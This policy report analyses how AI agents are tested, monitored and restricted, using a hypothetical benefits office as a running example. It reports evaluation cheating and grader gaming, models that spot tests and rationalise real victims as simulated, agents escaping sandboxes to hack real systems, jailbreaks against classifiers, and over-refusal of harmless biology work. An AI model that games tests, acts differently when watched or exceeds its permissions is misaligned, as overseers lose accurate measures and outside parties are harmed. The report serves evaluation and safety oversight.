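Suppose the earnings database shows benefit payments as well as wages. When tested on old claims, the agent can learn the official decision by checking whether payments started after the application. It scores very well without reading the medical letters. New claims have no such payments, so its accuracy drops sharply in its first week of use.

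In December 2025 CAISI published *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, an account by Hamin and Edelman of such shortcuts in its own tests. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester has implemented it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model obtains information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task as intended. The payment records in the benefits office would be an example of solution contamination.

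CAISI built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations, which record every step an agent took. The tool found successful cheating in at least these shares of the logs:

- 0.3 per cent on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, through solution contamination;
- 0.1 per cent on SWE-bench Verified through solution contamination, and 0.2 per cent through grader gaming;
- 4.8 per cent on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws, through grader gaming.

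Cheating at this rate would barely affect a comparison on SWE-bench Verified between models five points apart, but on CVE-Bench it could change the order of two close competitors. The figures are lower bounds because the tool may have missed some cases. They also combine CAISI's past logs, so a particular model may have cheated much more often than the average.

Agents make the problem harder because an agent that can write and run code has many unintended ways to finish a task, as NIST points out, and a tester can't foresee them all. As with leaked questions, the score doesn't reveal the cheating, so testers have to look for it in the transcripts. NIST warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. If one transcript in 1,000 contains it, a tester who reads 200 at random has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing a case. A search tool can check every transcript, but testers still need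 to know how much it misses. They could find out by planting known examples of cheating among the transcripts and counting how many the tool catches.

Hamin and Edelman also recommend closing loopholes in the tasks, stating the rules in the prompt, and agreeing on which tools an agent may use in each benchmark. Without that agreement, one evaluator may count an internet search as cheating and another may count it as good research.

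### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use, but it may also behave worse if it infers that its actions can't hurt anyone. Testers therefore need to know what the model infers about its situation, as well as whether it detects a test.

Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning in the 100 challenges for both kinds of suspicion. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained the correct statement that the replies from its tools were made up. Its 32 per cent attack rate may therefore be higher than it would be on the real internet, though the attacks still broke the rules of the task. The same statement about tool replies appeared in 24 per cent of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and in fewer than 10 per cent for the other models.

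A model that suspects its conduct is being tested creates the opposite error. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45 per cent of the time that it was a test of conduct. Anthropic's later models were much more suspicious and attacked far less. Better training or better recognition of tests could explain the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which it was. AISI's data cannot settle the question because suspicion and good conduct rose together.

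A tester can check the model's reasoning for signs that it recognized the test, or ask the model afterward. Both methods rely on the model's own account, which may be incomplete. Varying the clues that it is a test is more informative. If an agent behaves well in an obviously artificial office and badly in a realistic one, the good result came from the artificial setting. But removing every clue is difficult. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment with some countermeasures against recognition, and the agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator.

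The July incident gives testers a strong reason not to excuse bad conduct when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation, because Mythos 5 described real people as part of the exercise. In the replay study it often did so on very weak grounds, such as that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 such justifications, all of which supported the conclusion that let the agent carry on. They suspect that training rewarded this kind of reasoning because it helped models finish tasks, but they had no access to the training process and their evidence is indirect. OpenAI has also found models suspecting a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

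### Failures too rare to appear

If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, a tester who runs 1,000 tests has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. The tester still learns something from a clean result, and can calculate how much with simple arithmetic.

Let p be the true failure rate. The chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the tests are independent. The usual 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Any higher rate would make such a clean run very surprising. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

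p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 333. That would mean up to 30,000 failures a day in a system used ten million times a day, and up to 1,200 a year at the benefits office, which handles 400,000 claims a year. The real number may be zero, but the tests cannot rule out failures at these levels. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

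The formula also assumes that the tests resemble use. GPT-5.5's 500 clean runs give a bound of 0.6 per cent, yet the model attacked frequently in the replay. The bound may be correct for challenges like the 100 in the test, but it does not apply to an agent that starts from a half-finished attack. The formula assumes that runs are independent, too. Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs were three attempts at each of the 100 challenges. The bound is 1 per cent if those attempts were independent, but it rises to 3 per cent if the model always does the same thing in the same challenge, because there were then only 100 distinct tests.

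Testers can run far fewer tests if they know which cases can cause failures. Suppose the benefits agent can fail badly only on claims with contradictory medical letters, and one claim in 1,000 has them. If the agent passes 3,000 tests on such claims, testers can bound its rate of bad failures at 1 in 1,000 for those claims and one in a million for all claims. The second bound depends on the assumption that the agent doesn't fail badly on other claims.

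Near misses can reveal a rare failure before it happens. AISI recorded how far each agent went in 100 challenges, from looking into an outsider's project to delivering malicious code. Every model frequently looked into outsiders' projects, and all except Opus 5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders. GPT-5.5 did this despite its score of zero, so recording the earlier steps revealed a risk that the score didn't show.

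Developers can also search the enormous number of records they already have. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged, and found no further cases as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful failure rate, because in many of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to reach a real system.

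Running more ordinary tests will not reveal a failure that the model avoids during testing. AISI found no sabotage when it tested whether three Anthropic models would undermine safety research, but it warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. Such a failure does not occur at random, so the 3/n formula does not apply to it.

### Red teaming and changing the environment

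A red team deliberately searches for failures in a system. The team and the system's owner first agree on what counts as a failure, what access the testers have and how long they may spend. The testers then try an attack, study the response and change their approach. They record each success in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. After the owner has fixed the problem, the team tries new variations of the attack, since the fix may stop only the original one.

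A fixed list of attacks can't adapt in this way. CAISI tested agent hijacking, an attack that uses hidden instructions like those in the fraudster's letter. NIST concluded from these experiments that evaluations need to adapt, because red teaming can expose weaknesses in systems that already resist known attacks. Public competitions let many more people look for such weaknesses, and CAISI considers them a distinctive way to assess security.

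A red team may find nothing simply because it ran out of time or ideas. Its report should therefore state how many hours it worked, what access it had and how many attempts it made, so that a buyer can judge how thorough the search was.

Testers can also change the environment while the agent is working. In a fixed test of the benefits agent, the office gives it a claim and watches what it does, which shows its behavior in one situation. Halfway through the test, the office could instead withdraw the agent's permission to approve claims and see whether it stops. Changing one thing at a time shows what the agent's behavior depends on, and it lets testers check situations that might rarely come up on their own.

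The replay study shows the value of this. The original transcript did not show whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known more about its target. The researchers varied the facts and the instructions separately, and found that the model's conduct did not change when it was given more facts but changed greatly when it was given a ban. They also questioned the model after every turn of the 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. The further it got with the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

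Changing the environment takes more runs and more work, though. Testing nine versions of the summary took 225 runs per model, where a single fixed version would have taken 25. Each of the agent's actions also needs a believable response, which AISI used another model to generate. That model's mistakes can reveal to the agent that it is being tested, which is one reason the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison. When the environment reacts to each agent, two models may also face quite different tests, so their scores are harder to compare.

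### Grading the gap

The most serious gap is in dealing with models that recognize when they are being tested. Testers can often detect that a model suspects a test, but they have no dependable way to hide a test from a capable model or to correct a score for its suspicions. Developing one will require basic research, as will developing a test for misbehavior that a model would postpone until it expected to succeed.

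Tests of how AI systems behave exist, but they have not been shown to predict behavior in use. The studies above mainly compare simulations with one another, and the large disagreements among the simulations are a reason for caution about all of them. Public money could pay for studies that publish a prediction of a system's behavior before its release and compare it with the system's record a year later. Developers or agencies would have to share that record.

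Transcript search can already catch cheating that a score does not show, and CAISI uses it on its own evaluations. Its accuracy is unproven, but researchers could measure it at modest cost by planting examples of cheating in transcripts. Red teaming finds real weaknesses, but a small benefits office usually cannot afford it because skilled testers are expensive. A team shared between agencies would help more than new research.

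The statistical methods for measuring rare failures are settled, but they require too many tests. No agency has the means to assemble three million realistic claims, each with a trustworthy answer. An office that needs a failure rate of one in a million will have to rely partly on limits on what the agent can do and on checks of its work after release.

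## Monitoring systems after release

Monitoring is meant to catch failures that testing missed. CAISI's main work on it is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4. It catalogues the difficulties but doesn't recommend a method or test any product.

### How CAISI compiled the catalogue

CAISI held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first two were attended by 33 experts from federal agencies and 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the third, held with NIST's AI Consortium, by 157 people. These figures add up to 216, but AI 800-4 gives the total as over 250. CAISI also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through their references and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' comments by topic, and CAISI did the same with excerpts from the papers.

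This method shows which problems practitioners notice, but not how common or harmful each one is. The literature search also stopped in June 2025, so it missed everything learned from the agent incidents of 2026.

Rao and colleagues divide the problems into gaps, barriers and open questions. A gap is an under-explored or neglected area, such as how caseworkers' habits change when they work with an agent. A barrier is a known obstacle, such as having no staff to produce correct answers for comparison. An open question is one that nobody has settled, such as how often to check. The distinction helps funders because research can fill a gap, whereas a barrier may call for staff or a change in the law, and some open questions only need a decision. Rao and colleagues accept that the groups overlap. They treat detecting deceptive behaviour as a barrier, but NIST's announcement of their report lists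 methods for detecting it among the gaps.

### The six categories

AI 800-4 sorts monitoring into six categories. The table applies them to the benefits office, and its last column lists the gaps and barriers that Rao and colleagues found.

| Category | What the office would record | From whom | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | How often the agent's decisions are correct | The agent's logs; caseworkers who decide a sample afresh | Gaps: baselines and thresholds, ways to compare models. Barriers: detecting drift, scarce correct answers, the effort of long-term tracking |
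| Operations | Breakdowns, delays, cost per claim | The supplier and the cloud host | Gap: indirect costs, such as extra staff time. Barrier: logs scattered across systems |
| Human factors | How often caseworkers overrule the agent; whether claimants understand its letters | Caseworkers and claimants | Gaps: how people and the system influence each other, who the users are, what they intend, neglected usage data. Barrier: the burden of collecting feedback |
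| Security | Attacks on the agent; attempts by the agent to evade checks | The office's security team and the supplier | Barrier: detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Whether decisions follow the law and use follows the supplier's terms | Lawyers, auditors and the supplier | Gap: little tracking of breaches of terms of service. Barrier: complicated, changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether wrong refusals fall mainly on one group; whether people stop applying | Claimants, charities, statistical agencies | Gaps: measures of benefit to people, incident logs that capture widespread harm. Barrier: tracking open-weight models |

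Human factors had the widest range of problems and made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected them. An office can easily collect poor evidence about human factors. Attendees warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. If caseworkers sign the agent's refusals without reading them, they will overrule few of its decisions, which will make the agent look accurate.

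Large-scale harm can be invisible in individual files. Suppose an AI agent processing claims asks self-employed claimants for a document it doesn't need, and one in 20 gives up. Their files show only withdrawn claims, so nobody logs an incident. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to monitor because the developer can't see all their uses or recall them.

It is still an open question who should monitor AI systems after release, what they should monitor, and when, why and how. Deciding who should monitor is hard for the benefits office because the supplier knows when the model changes and the office knows when the law changes, so neither can easily watch for problems from both alone.

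### A rule change the agent misses

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives or in how well it performs. Suppose that on 1 July a new rule lets self-employed claimants deduct more expenses from their earnings, and the agent carries on using the old rule. Until then it was right on 95 per cent of claims in every group. It is now right on only 55 per cent of claims from self-employed people, who make one claim in ten. Its overall accuracy falls to

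0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91%.

The office handles about 7,700 claims a week, so it now makes roughly 300 more wrong decisions every week.

Some monitoring software checks for drift by comparing new inputs with old ones. It would miss this failure because the claims look the same as they did in June and only the correct decisions have changed. To detect it, the office needs a log, a correct answer and a threshold.

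For each claim, the office should log the documents the agent read, the versions of the model and of the rules it consulted, its steps and its decision. An investigator could then quickly see that decisions made after 1 July still relied on the old rule. But the supplier may hold the record of the agent's steps, while a cloud company holds the database queries and the office holds the final decision. If their records use different claim numbers, or one company deletes its logs after 30 days, nobody can reconstruct the case.

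In August 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a reference design to help civilian agencies meet the White House's logging requirements. It includes a tool for checking whether logs are usable and timely, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. That article is about using logs to catch and reconstruct attacks. A log good enough for that could still omit which benefit rule an AI agent applied.

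To get correct answers to compare with the agent's, the office draws 200 claims at random each week. Two caseworkers decide each claim separately, without seeing the agent's decision, and a supervisor settles disagreements. Many organisations have no such answers. Dolin and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, found that they are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Appeals, for example, might take months to show that something is wrong. The caseworkers can also make the same mistake as the agent. If they haven't learned the new rule either, they will agree with the agent, and its measured accuracy will stay at 95 per cent. A second AI model that checks the first has the same weakness if its instructions contain the old rule.

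At 95 per cent accuracy, a sample of 200 claims contains ten wrong decisions on average, but the number varies by chance. The office might set its threshold for investigating at 17 errors. If the claims are independent, the binomial distribution shows that an agent working normally will reach this threshold in 2.4 per cent of weeks, or about one false alarm every ten months. If accuracy falls to 91 per cent, the chance of an alarm is 63 per cent in any one week and 95 per cent within three weeks.

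| Weekly sample | Errors that trigger an investigation | False alarms | Chance of detecting the drift in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 claims of all kinds | 6 | 3.8% of weeks | 29% |
| 200 claims of all kinds | 17 | 2.4% of weeks | 63% |
| 50 claims from self-employed people | 6 | 3.8% of weeks | Almost 100% |

The small targeted sample does best because the office knew when the rule would change and whom it would affect. AI 800-4 leaves open whether to monitor on a regular schedule or when particular events occur. The office needs to do both, because only a regular sample of all claims can catch an unannounced change, such as a faulty model update.

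A threshold is only useful if there is a baseline to compare it with. If nobody measured the agent's accuracy on comparable claims before July, 18 errors in 200, or 91 per cent accuracy, could look acceptable even if accuracy had fallen. Workshop attendees asked whether baselines existed, and one found it unclear what the plan was once an anomaly appeared. The choice of measure can also distort behaviour. If the supplier's fee depends on accuracy, the supplier can raise the figure by having the agent pass every difficult claim to a caseworker.

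### Reporting incidents

Other offices that use the same agent may be making the same mistake, so the benefits office has a good reason to tell someone. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes two ways to do this. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body about a qualifying event.

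Incident reporting for AI is poorly organised. Several public databases collect incidents, but each has its own criteria, and attendees complained that tracking incidents depends heavily on news coverage. If an AI system's decisions about benefits got slightly worse, the news would probably never cover it. Attendees also didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Longpre and colleagues, cited in AI 800-4, note that there is no central body to receive reports.

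Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie cyber incident reporting to public policy purposes. The same approach would help with AI. A warning to other offices has to go out within days and describe the fault precisely. A report for national statistics can wait, but everyone must count incidents the same way.

In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation to a NIST workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) said that the White House's AI Action Plan calls for adding AI to existing guidance on incident response. More than 400 people took part in the workshop. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work that includes updating the agency's guidelines for cyber incidents, collecting evidence, sharing information and clarifying the duties of developers, deployers and users.

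Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, thinks that existing frameworks deal poorly with systems whose reasons for a decision are hidden. An organisation that can't tell how far a failure extends may shut down much more than it needs to. If the benefits office's log omitted the rule version, for example, the office might have to suspend the agent on every claim, even though nine in ten were unaffected.

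### The October 2026 practices

In October 2026 CAISI, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for a more dramatic kind of failure. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so breaks the limits its operator set on the task or weakens human oversight. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. The practices follow five stages:

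- **Prepare:** build technical controls, including ways to stop an agent quickly, and get staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, then test and protect the monitors themselves.
- **Respond:** keep and analyse the evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** check and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work.
- **Report:** coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

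In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a set of slides from a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, describes drills to help organisations prepare for AI failures and warns that few organisations are ready. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool that an organisation is using to judge whether a politically explosive video is genuine.

The definition excludes the drift in the benefits office, because an agent that applies an outdated rule is still doing its assigned task. It also excludes the fraudster's hidden message, because the agencies treat an agent that obeys an attacker as following instructions. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them. NSA (2026) urged all organisations that use the technology to adopt them. Its press release describes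 control incidents as having real-world impacts, but the practices include actions that affect no outside party, so an organisation that relied on the press release would count fewer incidents.

Two companies could grade the same event differently even if they used the same definition. The practices call for organisations to establish severity scores but also list such scores among the areas for future work.

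The advice to test the monitors addresses a real weakness. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies cautioned against relying only on AI to monitor AI. Yet Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that leading developers now rely almost entirely on AI to monitor AI in their test environments, because people can't read so much data. The agencies also recommend outside auditors.

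Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices recommend a channel for outsiders to report harm and coordination with affected parties. But they are voluntary, so they give a company no right to be told when an agent has broken into its systems.

### OpenAI's published incidents

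Most public knowledge of control incidents comes from the companies whose agents caused them. An OpenAI case in July 2026 prompted many disclosures, and Anthropic, Google and Meta also acknowledged that models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

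Such disclosures show that a failure can happen outside a simulation, and they let outsiders compare cases and find patterns that no single report could reveal. *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), a commentary in the trade publication CyberScoop, argues that nearly all of the year's agent incidents came through the software supply chain, the outside code that programs depend on. If that is right, checking what agents download could prevent many different incidents.

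A list of incidents, however, does not give a failure rate, and neither do a red team's findings. The list contains only incidents the company noticed and chose to publish. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading developers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a longer list may reflect better monitoring.

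The escapes also happened during testing and were dramatic enough for someone to notice, so they are weak evidence about released systems that make less noticeable mistakes. An office choosing a supplier should ask how many runs the supplier searched, how it searched them and which events it counted.

### Privacy, cost and secrecy

Monitoring can catch failures that tests miss and show developers how to improve later tests. The objections to monitoring are serious, but each applies much more to some kinds of monitoring than to others.

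Logs of benefit claims would contain medical letters and earnings, and a detailed log is another copy for someone to steal. Removing names may not be enough, since times and details of activity can identify a person. Some tools protect privacy by reporting only patterns across many users, but this loses detail. Tamkin and colleagues, who describe Anthropic's tool Clio, call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". A summary might show that refusals of self-employed people had risen, but not which claimants should get their money back. But the benefits office already holds the claim files, and the drift check adds little beyond version numbers and the decisions on a sample. Privacy is a much better reason not to send full logs to the supplier or a public database than it is for the office not to keep its own records. Sending the logs may also be illegal without consent.

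Monitoring can also be expensive. If a decision takes half an hour, having two caseworkers decide 200 claims takes 200 hours a week, the work of five full-time employees. The targeted sample of 50 takes a quarter of that time. The office can weigh the expense against about 300 extra wrong decisions a week, each of which may lead to an appeal or leave someone without money. Monitoring is harder for small offices because the sample size depends mainly on the precision they want. An office with 4,000 claims a year receives only about 77 a week, so it would need to pool its results with other offices or wait longer for an answer. Baker and colleagues, quoted in AI 800-4, expect that developers may have to accept slightly weaker models or higher computing bills to keep agents easy to monitor.

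Companies also want to protect trade secrets and avoid lawsuits. Publishing an unrepaired security flaw could help attackers, so there is good reason to report it confidentially first. But secrecy is a poor reason to withhold a record of how an agent decided someone's benefits. The office can require that record and notice of model updates in its contract. If disclosure is purely voluntary, the company with the most to lose from it decides what to disclose. One workshop attendee observed that some organisations have incentives to hide information that is useful to society but unfavourable to them.

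### Grading the gap

Operational monitoring is the most mature category because software companies tracked outages and delays long before generative AI. Public offices often cannot do it themselves because outside companies hold the logs. Contract terms and a common log format would help more than research would.

Checking a random sample against fresh decisions also works, but many offices can't afford to make enough of those decisions. Pooling samples across offices would help. Methods that detect falling accuracy with few or no correct answers to compare against could make checking much cheaper, but they remain unproven for work like benefit claims. Researchers could test them on past rule changes, where the right decisions are now known. Federal health programmes support related work on clinical AI, but its results may not apply to a benefits office.

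Two monitoring problems need basic research. Nobody has a dependable way to measure small harms spread across thousands of people, and a system may behave well only while it is watched, which is also a problem for testing.

Incident reporting mainly lacks institutions: a shared definition of an incident, a severity scale and an agreed place to send reports. Public money could fund a reporting centre, but only a law or a contract can require companies to use it. The October practices are unproven because they are too new for anyone to have compared organisations that follow them with those that don't.

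## Limiting what a system can do

Tests miss some failures and monitoring finds others too late, so an operator also needs limits that still hold when the model gets something wrong. The first limit is training the model to refuse some requests. Filters outside the model check its inputs and outputs. Permissions determine which tools and data an agent can use, a sandbox cuts it off from everything else, and runtime controls can stop an action before it takes effect.

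### Training a model to refuse

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on sample requests, rewarding it for refusing the harmful ones and answering the rest. This training requires no extra computation once the model is in use. But it does not guarantee that the model will refuse a harmful request, and the tendency to refuse can differ greatly between models from the same company.

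*BioFirewall* (2026), a study of biosecurity checks for AI agents, tested three Anthropic models on screening a mix of toxin and harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76 per cent of the toxins and 7 per cent of the harmless sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 83 and 38 per cent respectively, and Haiku 4.5 refused almost none of either. Refusing was not a safe response in this task, because it left the sequence unscreened. Refusal rates also don't show whether the model's training or a separate filter caused a refusal.

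Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI found this effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but the effect may not last if someone trains the model further. Durability matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can choose to run it without filters.

### Filters on inputs and outputs

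Most filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that label text as acceptable or not. Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its own, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Its staff write rules for what is allowed, use a model to generate example conversations from the rules, and train the classifier on them. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a field.

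Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86 to 4.4 per cent. That version needed 23.7 per cent more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

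*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor that needs much less extra computation, about 1 per cent. A probe screens every conversation using internal signals that the model already produces while generating its answer. Only suspicious conversations go on to a larger classifier, which assesses the question and answer together. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of conversations.

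There is weaker evidence that the new design is also harder to break. Red teamers looked for attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. They found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. If the new design were no better, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none, assuming independent attempts and equally skilled testers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

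AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Good filters can therefore greatly increase the work an attack requires, which will deter many people but perhaps not a well-funded state.

How much usefulness a system loses depends on how much harmless material its developer is willing to block. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. In August it narrowed the filter, which reduced these diversions by about 85 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. The average refusal rate can be tiny even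 when a whole profession can't use the product.

*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Buyers need to know that a guardrail exists. Anthropic at first hid from users the restrictions Fable 5 places on developing advanced language models. It later told Fortune (2026) that this had been "the wrong tradeoff" and that it would make the restrictions visible.

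### The base-rate problem

Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It raises

0.95 × 100 + 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 95 + 10,000 = 10,095 flags.

Only 95 of the flagged requests, or 0.94 per cent, are harmful, although the filter classifies about 99.9 per cent of all requests correctly. Harmful requests are so rare that even a very low error rate on ordinary requests produces far more false flags than correct ones.

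Automatic blocking may still be reasonable, because it stops 95 harmful requests and blocks one honest request in 1,000. Users may tolerate that if they can rephrase the question or get an answer from a weaker model. The same flag is a very poor basis for closing an account or calling the police, because the accusation would be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

If people reviewed each flag for three minutes, 10,095 flags a day would take about 505 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Each person would read about 160 conversations a day, of which one or two would be real cases. The rest would be innocent, and some would be very private. After so many false alarms, reviewers may start dismissing flags without reading them properly.

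| Change to the filter | Real flags a day | False flags a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| It catches every harmful request | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| A second check keeps 95% of real flags and clears 99% of false ones | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The reviewers' workload depends mostly on the number of false flags and hardly at all on how many harmful requests the system catches. This is why a two-stage design helps. The first stage can be over-cautious because it only sends a conversation to the second for a closer look. In an earlier version of Anthropic's system, Cunningham and colleagues passed about 10 per cent of traffic to the second stage. The last row of the table is optimistic, though, because it assumes the second stage doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, and two classifiers trained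 on similar examples may well do so.

### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for US nuclear weapons, knows which questions suggest that someone is trying to build a nuclear weapon, but much of that knowledge is secret. Anthropic has its users' conversations but must protect their privacy. In August 2025, the two announced a classifier to detect such questions, which they had built together without exchanging the secret knowledge or the conversations.

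NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs written at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and tested it on artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and the NNSA checked the results against the correct labels. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and classified 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly.

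These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so if h is the harmful share, 0.052 × h = 0.038 and h ≈ 0.73. A test with 300 prompts would contain only about 80 harmless ones. By the 3/n rule for rare failures, zero errors on 80 prompts is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of nearly 4 per cent. The test is far too small to distinguish a rate of 0.1 per cent from zero, and in the example above that difference meant 10,000 false flags a day.

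Anthropic tried the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. After events in the Middle East, it wrongly flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well on real conversations, but gave no error rates for them.

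Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and regards the project as security theatre. She argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her objection is strong against any claim that the classifier prevents people from building a nuclear weapon, but weaker against using it for monitoring, since a conversation can reveal someone's plans even when the model has no secrets to disclose. The project does show that a federal agency can contribute expertise that a company could not lawfully obtain on its own.

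### Permissions and tools

Software outside the model enforces an agent's permissions, so they don't depend on the model's judgement. If the benefits agent's account can read the earnings database but not write to it, the agent can't alter a record because of a fraudster's letter or a mistake, unless the database software has a flaw. An instruction not to alter records only makes the agent less likely to try. In AISI's replay study, even an explicit ban did not stop every attack.

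Many operators rely on such instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules people wrote in a coding agent's instruction file. By a strict standard, only 4.4 per cent of the rules had a matching built-in control. An automated count put the share at 16.6 per cent, but human annotators rejected about two-thirds of the matches it found. The other rules depended on the agent following them or on some control outside the product.

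Permissions take staff time and reduce convenience. Suppose the benefits office refuses 30 per cent of its 400,000 claims and a caseworker spends five minutes checking each refusal. The checks would take 10,000 hours a year, the work of about six people. Permissions also don't ensure that a permitted action is right, so an agent allowed to approve claims can still approve a fraudulent one.

### Sandboxes and runtime intervention

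A sandbox is an isolated environment that gives a program only the files and connections the operator has chosen. Engineers have long used sandboxes to contain untrusted software. In AISI's July incident, the agents' environment was open to the internet so that they could download tools. A fully isolated agent can't fetch what it needs. There are few published measurements of how much sandboxes slow agents down or how many tasks they prevent. The benefits office might lose little from isolating its agent, which needs only a few known connections.

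Runtime intervention means checking each step as it happens and stopping it if necessary. Anthropic's newer classifiers do this for text, examining an answer in batches while the model is still writing it. Agents are harder to control this way, because a step may be irreversible and a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look harmless. The check also has to finish before the action takes effect, so it adds a delay. AISI's monitoring took days to detect an attack in July, which is too slow to stop a step as it happens.

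An operator cannot always rely on inspecting an agent's code beforehand and approving only safe programs, as Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. One of his examples is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven, is true. Running it for a million steps without incident does not prove that the next step is safe.

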